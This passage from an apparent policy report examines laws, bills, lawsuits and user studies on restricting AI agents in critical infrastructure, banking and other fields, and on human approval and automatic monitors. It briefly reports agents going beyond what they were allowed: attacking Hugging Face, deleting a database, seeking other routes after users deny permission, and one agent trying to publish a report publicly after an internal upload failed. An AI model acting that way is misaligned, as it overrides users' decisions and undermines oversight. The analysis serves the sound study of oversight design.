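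Human oversight in this sense is weaker than human approval. A grid operator could let an agent act all day as long as a trained engineer watched and could stop it. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. An engineer who is watching can halt a slow mistake, but PocketOS's agent deleted its database in nine seconds, and only the built-in constraints would help against a failure that fast.

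*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk rules address. EU legislators therefore accept something close to premise 1, that people cannot foresee an agent's next action. But they draw a milder conclusion than supporters of restriction do, and allow a company that meets the requirements to sell its system to any power station.

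The same regulation postponed those requirements, which were due to apply to the listed uses on 2 August 2026. The postponement took effect six days before that date. The requirements will now apply on 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. Until 2 December 2027, the Act does not oblige a European grid operator to put a high-risk agent under human oversight.

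The Act will not apply to a system already on the market before the deadline unless its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. For example, a water company could buy an exempt system in 2029 if the first copy went on sale in November 2027. Agents may lose this exemption sooner than ordinary software, because developers often replace the underlying model, which might count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

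### Which agents the EU rules would cover

For infrastructure, whether the restrictions apply to an AI system depends mostly on whether it is a "safety component". Under the July amendment, a system that only improves efficiency, convenience or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Many agents are used for automation, so many cases will depend on whether the agent's failure would endanger health and safety.

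The European Commission published examples alongside its draft guidelines, and its *Critical Infrastructure* page shows how fine the distinctions can be. AI that adjusts traffic lights or senses pressure in a drinking-water system is high-risk, but AI that forecasts electricity demand is not. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns, but a very similar system that only flags anomalies for an operator to check is not.

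The example of a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes is harder to defend. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead operators and affect the electricity supply, but places the system outside the high-risk category because the link between the system and the harm is indirect. A court might disagree, since the amended Act includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The example also fits poorly with premise 2, that people cannot foresee which systems an agent will damage, because indirect effects are the hardest to foresee.

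The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with varying levels of autonomy, so it covers agents without naming them. The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes that describe what an assessment body is competent to examine. Dividing a job among several agents does not avoid the rules, because the draft guidelines treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system.

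General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the Act relies on the purpose a provider intends for its system. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent counts as high-risk if a company markets it as suitable for almost anything. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this classification if the company's advertising promotes those uses.

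A customer can also take on the seller's duties. If a waterworks connects a general-purpose office agent to its valves, it changes the agent's purpose and may become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The original developer must then help the waterworks, for instance by disclosing known ways the agent fails, unless the developer had clearly ruled out converting the agent to high-risk use. Developers therefore have a good reason to rule this out, which would leave the waterworks responsible for a model it did not build and cannot fully inspect.

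### Montana and Illinois

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is one of the few American laws aimed directly at AI that controls critical infrastructure. If an AI system controls such a facility, even partly, the organisation that deployed it must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards agency. The rule would cover an agent that operated a facility's pumps or switches. The law does not forbid any use or require a person to approve the agent's actions.

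Most of the Act, however, limits regulation. It protects the private use of computing for lawful purposes, and allows state and local governments to restrict that use only where doing so is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A broad ban on agents in Montana's power stations would have to pass that test, and unpredictability alone might not be enough to justify it.

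In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI and prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for some support tasks if they review the results. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law applies to both agents and chatbots, so an agent may book a session but not conduct one. It shows that a legislature can ban a dangerous task without banning AI from the whole field. However, the law is mainly meant to ensure that qualified people provide care, and that reason for the ban would remain even if AI were perfectly predictable.

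### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

The restriction closest to a complete exclusion of AI concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use them requires positive human action. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further by committing the US to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing such a decision. That would include some of the early-warning work in which computers raised a false alarm in 1980. A later administration can replace such a review.

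In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not backed by a treaty and gives neither country a way to check the other's systems. None of these commitments mentions agents, but all are broad enough to cover them.

Rules for conventional weapons are looser. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and testing must show that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The testing rule requires predictability, but lets officials decide how much evidence is enough.

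The directive covers drones that choose their own targets but not autonomous cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a military agent that broke into computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which is why the ICRC wants one. The United States and more than 50 other countries have endorsed a declaration on responsible military use of AI, but it is not legally binding.

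### Certification rules that never mention AI

Some of the strictest limits on agents come from rules that regulators wrote long before agents existed. A US rule for large passenger aircraft requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a target of no more than one per billion flight hours. No single fault may cause such a failure. The rules apply to the aircraft's equipment, so they don't restrict an airline's use of an agent to rebook passengers.

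Nobody proves the figure by flying. The three billion failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence would take 1,000 aircraft about 342 years of non-stop flight. Manufacturers calculate it instead. If three independent computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, which those of three copies of one AI model would not be.

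This method suits parts that wear out. Software doesn't, so regulators examine how it was developed. For the most critical software, engineers must trace each requirement to code and the code back to a requirement, and test every condition that affects a decision. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no engineer wrote, none of which corresponds to a requirement. There is therefore no accepted way to qualify an agent for a task where its error could bring down an aircraft, however well it performs in trials.

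An aircraft manufacturer might still use an agent if a simple, certified program could reject its unsafe commands. The aircraft's safety would then depend on that program. Melo and colleagues proposed such a filter, and in aviation engineers can write down many of the dangerous states, such as flying too slowly.

Medical device rules have a similar effect. A manufacturer must show that a device is safe and effective for a stated use, and a general-purpose agent has no single stated use. In Europe, the July amendments require the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in aircraft. These approval systems put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, so legislators do not have to decide whether agents in general are predictable, as they would for a new ban.

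### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

The main American proposal about agents, the AI AGENT Act, would widen their access in some areas. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a draft on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It is before the Senate's commerce committee.

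It deals with agents that act for consumers on large online platforms, meaning services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The discussion draft, the US Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets out the following process:

1. The company that provides an agent registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC may let it vouch for its own compliance.
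2. A customer authorises the agent in a way that is documented, limited in scope and revocable.
3. The platform gives the agent access through a dedicated interface, on the same terms as the customer.
4. Within 180 days of registration, the FTC or an independent certification body evaluates the provider's submission.

An agent could apparently work in customers' accounts for months before anyone outside the company had assessed it, which is a much weaker safeguard than certification before use. Certification by a recognised body would create a presumption that the provider complies, though the FTC could rebut it.

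Under the draft legislation, an AI agent would owe its user duties like those of a trustee or a lawyer. It would have to protect the user's data, keep real-time records of its actions and exercise ordinary care. It would not be allowed to favour itself at the user's expense, pass its authority to another agent without permission, or use the data for advertising. No contract or consent form could waive these duties, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

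One duty forbids an agent to cause "reasonably foreseeable harm". It probably concerns kinds of harm, and the kinds were mostly foreseeable even in the 2026 testing incidents. A provider therefore probably couldn't escape this duty by arguing that no particular harm was foreseeable, even if premise 1 were true in its broadest form. Another duty forbids actions that conflict with the user's directions or reasonable expectations, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them, so an agent that bought eggs without asking would breach it.

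It is less clear whether providers can keep such promises. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, writes that keeping agents faithful and verifying that they have not strayed is a very hard technical problem, and doubts that even willing providers can entirely control them. The draft makes some allowance for this by requiring providers to take "reasonable measures" and letting the FTC hold them responsible for a pattern of violations. However, the FTC must count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine, so one fault shared by a million copies of an agent could lead to a ruinous fine.

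The bill does not specify who pays when an authenticated agent exceeds its instructions. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a good hotel in New York and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The loss could fall on the customer, the hotel, the platform or the provider. Terms like Wells Fargo's, which treat everything an agent starts as authorised by the customer, might therefore still apply if the bill became law. Warner has separately asked the Treasury how existing law divides such losses in finance.

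### Could banks still refuse?

The draft covers "personal finance," among other services. JPMorgan Chase probably has enough customers to count as a large platform, but a firm such as Morgan Stanley may not. If a bank qualifies, blocking all outside agents would be hard to reconcile with the customer's right to appoint one.

A ban on shared passwords would be easier to keep. Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill envisages a separate access route for agents, with its own security rules, and does not address agents that operate a customer's browser as if they were the customer. A separate route would let banks tell agents from customers. It would not necessarily justify limiting agents to read-only access, because customers can pay bills and agents are supposed to have the same terms. However, the FTC could set narrower terms for finance.

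A bank could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent repeatedly helped fraud or if the customer had withdrawn consent. It could also refuse an agent that failed the bank's published security standards, but it would have to report the refusal to the FTC, explain it to the provider and allow time (provisionally 14 days) to fix the fault. The provider could appeal, and the FTC could order access if the refusal was arbitrary. Under these rules, a bank that thinks agents are unpredictable in general would need evidence about a particular agent to refuse it, which reverses the burden of proof that most supporters of restriction want.

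The law that established the FTC exempts banks from its authority over unfair practices. The draft lifts a similar exemption for common carriers, such as telephone companies, but not the one for banks. It requires the FTC to write its rules together with the bank regulators, so Congress may intend those regulators to enforce the right of access. However, the draft does not give them that job.

Security is the strongest objection to mandatory access. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it might give intruders more ways into a platform. Warner regards the bill as protection. After the October reports about agents in bank accounts, the senator called for Congress to pass it to put "basic guardrails" in place, according to Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate*. Both views are reasonable, because the bill would replace unidentified agents using a customer's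 password with registered ones that leave records, but would probably also increase the number of agents in accounts.

### Bills aimed at developers

Warner has also proposed other measures. He planned to reintroduce a bill that would make financial regulators address AI-generated content that could disrupt markets, according to PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk* (2026). The Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency their most advanced models at least 21 days before release. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the fine for failing to comply would be at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available.

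In October Warner joined Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim to introduce the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* links the bill to executives' warnings about rogue agents and to voters' anxiety. The bill's title does not show whether any duty to manage risk would fall on developers, on the organisations that use their models, or on both.

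Members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills within days of the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown if a system might cause catastrophic harm (Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). Such an order would simultaneously affect every hospital and bank that relied on the model, so they would need a substitute ready. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte, would put the development and deployment of the most advanced models under federal oversight.

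Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the most sweeping bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The regulator would be a new cabinet-level agency, according to MeriTalk. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison (OECD, *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development*, 2026).

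The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is broader than the scope of Yampolskiy's proof, which concerned systems smarter than any person. Some models already on sale might qualify, depending on how a court read "broad range". The ban on deployment would then remove them from every field, including critical ones.

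In October, Sanders called for an immediate pause on AI after reading that unauthorised agents were active in bank accounts. If current models do not qualify, the bill would hardly affect that problem, because the agents run on models that companies have already released. A pause on development could prevent later models from making the problem worse, but it would leave the released ones in place. A rule about logins would deal with the current problem.

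Existing state laws on advanced models also regulate development. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report such incidents within 72 hours. Neither law imposes duties on a power company that only uses these models, although the company might learn from the published reports.

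Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Better testing might catch some dangerous behaviour before an agent reached a hospital, but the plan has no rules on how hospitals may use agents.

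### Two lawsuits

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity.

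California sued OpenAI four days later over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This allegation is in tension with premise 1 of the argument for restriction. The two can be consistent if OpenAI could have foreseen some kind of escape but not its target or scale, which is roughly what the company's own account suggests. If a court accepted the state's claim, developers would have a reason to act on early warnings, but the ruling would not determine where anyone may use an agent.

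Sorted by whether they limit use or development, the measures look like this:

| Measure | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Use restriction | Law, with duties from December 2027 |
| Montana, AI-controlled infrastructure | Use restriction | In force |
| Illinois, AI therapy | Use restriction | In force |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Use restriction | US policy and a US–Chinese statement |
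| Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons | Mainly a use restriction | Internal military rule |
| Aircraft certification | Use restriction | In force |
| AI AGENT Act | Use restriction, with a right of access | In a Senate committee |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Could be either | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Duty on developers that could interrupt use | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Both | Introduced |
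| Secure A.I. Development Act | Limit on development | Introduced |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Mainly a limit on development | Proposed in September |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Limit on development | In force; from January 2027 |
| Amodei's plan | Limit on development | Proposal |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Limit on development | Pending |
| California's lawsuit | Liability for a developer's safeguards | Pending |

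### The case against new rules

David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to control it, usually to the disadvantage of smaller rivals. The charge has some force, because a company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford outside tests and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and Anthropic would be helping to design the rules it has to follow. A revenue threshold like New York's answers part of the objection by exempting small developers, though it would not help a rival that grew past it.

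The charge applies less well to use restrictions. Anthropic and its competitors would lose customers under a rule that barred agents from handling prescriptions or operating power switches, so they would have little reason to seek one. Certification is an exception, because an expensive assessment can protect the companies that have already passed it.

President Trump objects to regulation more broadly. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while accepting that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month he had been willing to accept guardrails that did not leave the United States far behind China. That concern applies most directly to limits on development, since a pause would slow American laboratories but not Chinese ones. Requiring doctors in American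 hospitals to approve an agent's prescriptions would less obviously put the United States behind China, although slower adoption could reduce the income that pays for new models.

The White House also objects to states acting separately, arguing in a statement quoted by Maui Now that a "patchwork" of conflicting laws would undermine innovation. A company that sold one agent in 50 states might have to build several versions. A December 2025 executive order threatens to withhold federal funds from states over their AI laws. Schatz and other Democratic senators have introduced a bill to stop the order from taking effect, arguing that states should not suffer for protecting people while Congress has yet to act.

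The division does not follow party lines exactly. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposes the administration's efforts to stop states from regulating AI. In October he argued that an AI company could compensate one customer whose account an agent had emptied, but would go bankrupt if agents emptied millions of accounts. This is an argument against relying on lawsuits after the harm is done, and it depends on the risk that copies of the same model fail together. Compulsory insurance or a cap on what agents can transfer might address the same concern without a ban.

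The bills now in Congress will lapse if it does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors can reintroduce them, but to become law each one would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

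## Do restrictions work, and what do they cost?

A restriction on agents is easiest to enforce when one organisation owns the equipment and issues the passwords. A power company can keep an agent away from its switchgear by not giving it an account on the control network. Banks that want to keep out their customers' agents will find it harder, because customers have valid passwords and can share them with their agents.

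### Telling an agent from a customer

Even people who are wary of AI agents sometimes give them login details. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* expresses unease about agents that make financial decisions, but also describes giving an AI tool login details so that it could look at a few specific items.

Banks built their defences for human users, as speakers pointed out in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, but some of those defences can still help. Bank of America, Citi, HSBC and others use BioCatch software that analyses how a customer types, clicks and holds the phone, and compares this with the customer's past habits (American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming*). These signals can suggest that a bot has logged in, but it is much harder to tell whether the bot is working for the customer or for a thief.

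Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose a bank has ten million logins a day, 10,000 of them by agents, and its detector catches 95% of the agents but wrongly flags 0.5% of people. The bank would block 9,500 agents and about 50,000 customers, so about five out of six blocked logins would belong to people. A less sensitive detector would block fewer customers but let more agents through, and the bank would not know how many. Charles Schwab's count of blocked agents, for example, leaves out any that the company failed to recognise.

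This would be easier if agents identified themselves. American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table* argues that payment networks, AI companies and bot-detection firms each see only part of a transaction, so they and the banks would have to agree on a common method. A register like the one in Senator Warner's bill would still miss agents whose makers never signed up.

### Safeguards that users switch off

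Inside an organisation, a restriction can fail because staff find it tiresome. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had used a mode that skips these requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

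The figures show what many people do with a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. They do not measure disobedience, because many of these users were free to change the settings. An employer can lock the settings on its own systems, but not on an employee's personal laptop. Staff who use forbidden agents have a reason to hide it, so it is hard to find out how many do.

Agents can get round a refusal too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that agents look for another route when a user denies permission, because developers designed them to. This is useful if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the whole idea. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, but an automatic check blocked the attempt.

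### Do people notice a dangerous request?

Human approval depends on people reading what they approve. They don't do this reliably because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough.

Anthropic commissioned the largest experiment. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

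The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through, hardly better than the classifier alone.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since auto mode lets customers run its agents for longer. The testers were not working on their own projects, and might have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic found a similar pattern in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

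Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of requests. This is weak evidence that users approve requests without checking them, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of all requests.

People did much better in a smaller experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven.

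The difference is probably due largely to how common the bad actions were. They made up 39% of the actions in Yan's simulation, and the requests described them in plain language. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to real work.

Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The average number of requests fell from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They approved every one of the seven more often than the first group did:

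| Action the user had not asked for | Approved by people who reviewed everything | Approved by people whose own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Buy travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 61% |
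| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people who had chosen "never" or "allow" for that kind of action, so it is not an exact comparison. The overall blocking rates include everyone, and they are evidence against the idea that people automatically become more careful when they get fewer requests. Some of the actions were fairly harmless. Without the call to the airport, the first group's blocking rate would have been about 68%.

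Attention alone is not enough to catch a fault that is hard to see. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a hidden way. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden faults. Some made only general checks, and others found evidence of a fault but misread it.

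Approval requests can also leave out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the command would do; some reports involved both. For instance, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine but gives no information about the code inside.

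Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices such as accepting hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for them when supervising an agent, sometimes without noticing the trick. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and some became more vulnerable to manipulation elsewhere.

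Experienced users give AI agents more autonomy but also interrupt them more often, according to an Anthropic study of millions of interactions described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have stopped checking each action and step in when something goes wrong. That can work for code in a test folder, but not for a payment or a deletion that takes effect before anyone can react.

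Nearly half of the agent activity on Anthropic's programming interface was software development. There is much less evidence about how carefully a nurse or a grid engineer would review an agent's requests.

### Agents that are too fast to follow

An article on Mondaq argues that people can no longer oversee the most advanced agents directly, because these agents act too quickly, handle too much data and exchange messages with too many other systems for a person to follow and respond in time. It recommends that machines monitor the agents while people supervise at a higher level, much as factory workers rely on safety systems that turn thousands of readings into a few warnings. It adds that most of the necessary monitoring tools are immature, so companies should generally start with simpler uses.

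Suppose an agent acts every two seconds and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each action. The agent takes 14,400 actions in an eight-hour day, and one person would need 120 hours to review them all. If only 1% of the actions need approval, the reviews take 72 minutes.

The main reply to the Mondaq article is that people do not have to follow everything an agent does if an organisation requires approval only for the few actions that nobody can undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists flagging irreversible actions and reviewing an agent's plan before it starts among the alternatives to simple approve-or-reject requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request show whether the user could recover from the action.

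People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. However, they may reject many plans because they dislike the design rather than because they spotted a danger. A safe plan also does not guarantee safe actions, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do.

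Restricting actions by type also requires sorting them correctly. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, then simulated a ban on each type of action. The classifier let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. When it referred uncertain cases to a person, 11% of the banned tools still got through without review, and the share of permitted tools that it blocked or referred rose to 7%. Yan deliberately included many ambiguous tools. A hospital could avoid some of these errors by writing by hand a short, fixed list of restricted actions, such as dispensing a drug or erasing a patient's record.

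Even with a good list, reviewers can approve actions they should reject. In Yan's experiment, about a third of the people who reviewed everything approved a permanent deletion that the user had not requested. An automatic check can reject obvious mistakes first, so that a person with enough time and knowledge reviews only a few requests. Anthropic reports favourable results for auto mode but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

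### What a broad ban would lose

Some proposals would restrict "AI" in critical fields, which covers far more than agents. Hurricane forecasting shows what a rule that broad could cost.

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in late June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Conventional models solve equations that describe the atmosphere's physics. Google DeepMind's model learned patterns from global weather data and nearly 5,000 past storms, and it can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute (Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026)). On average, its three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

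*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the centre's own review of the 2025 season, found that DeepMind's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the official forecasts up to three days ahead, and did better in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead. The model's lead grew in the 2026 season. By 6 September, it had beaten the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The official five-day forecasts in the Atlantic were wrong by an average of 162 nautical miles in 2025, so an error 30% smaller would be about 113 nautical miles.

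The official forecasts already draw on AI models, so a ban would probably make them worse, but that 30% doesn't show by how much. Still, the benefit of AI can be large in an individual storm. When Hurricane Isaias approached in October 2026, conventional models first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly pointed to the western Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

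The meteorologist Michael Lowry told KJZZ that forecasters do not know why the model gets a forecast right or wrong. Its predictions can also change sharply from one run to the next. For Hurricane Lowell, the model had the smallest average error, but the official forecast moved towards the right track more steadily. The centre accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials cannot keep reversing an evacuation.

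None of this supports premise 1 or 2 of the argument for restriction. Those premises are about an agent's next action and the systems it may damage, and the hurricane model takes no actions. A bad forecast could still lead to a bad evacuation order, but specialists compare several models before they issue the official forecast, and they can measure each model's errors after every storm. A ban on AI in emergency planning would remove the model anyway, unless it covered only agents.

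A rule for agents can also slow work down. Participants who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that pace, 300 requests would take about 40 minutes, and a careful review would take longer. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, although this may be because more productive teams adopted it sooner.

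### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Regulators have dealt with fast, damaging software before without banning it. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that stop an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or looks like an error or a duplicate. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Most of the rule took effect in July 2011.

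A year later, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how:

1. Knight's order-routing program still contained code that the company had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told this code when an order was complete, and did not test the code again.
2. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old code's "on" switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
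3. On 1 August, customers' orders activated the old code on that server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market after it had already filled the customers' requests.
4. From 212 small orders, the program made four million trades in 154 stocks.

People had chances to stop it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in one account. While trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old code there too.

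The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. No human reviewer could have reacted in that time, but an automatic limit could have blocked further orders.

Knight's program was ordinary software, not an AI agent, and made no choices of its own, but its failure still surprised the company. A cap on the firm's total position would have limited the loss even if nobody knew about the old code, just as a cap on refunds can limit losses from a customer-service agent that grants them too freely.

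The market access rule had been in force for more than a year, and Knight believed it was complying. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate that, through a drafting error, said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it fixed that problem without reviewing its controls more widely.

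The SEC fined Knight $12 million after the damage was done, in its first case under the rule, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case is poor evidence against automatic limits, because Knight lacked an effective one at the point where orders left for the market. But it shows that a regulator can't rely on a company's assurance that its limits work. An inspector could instead push a test system past its limit and see whether the orders stop. The same test would suit an agent's spending cap or a bank's kill switch.

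### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare critical fields that restrict agents with similar ones that do not. The approval experiments measure whether people notice a bad request, not whether a hospital with an approval rule harms fewer patients.

Researchers may soon be able to roughly compare the effects of US banks' policies on agents. Wells Fargo lets customers use agents at their own risk, while Morgan Stanley blocks them. Researchers could compare unwanted payments per 1,000 customers before and after each policy began. But customers who want to use agents may move to banks that allow them, and a bank that makes customers bear the losses may record fewer of those losses. Researchers would also have to account for the downsides of blocking agents, such as missed interest and human errors that an agent would have avoided.

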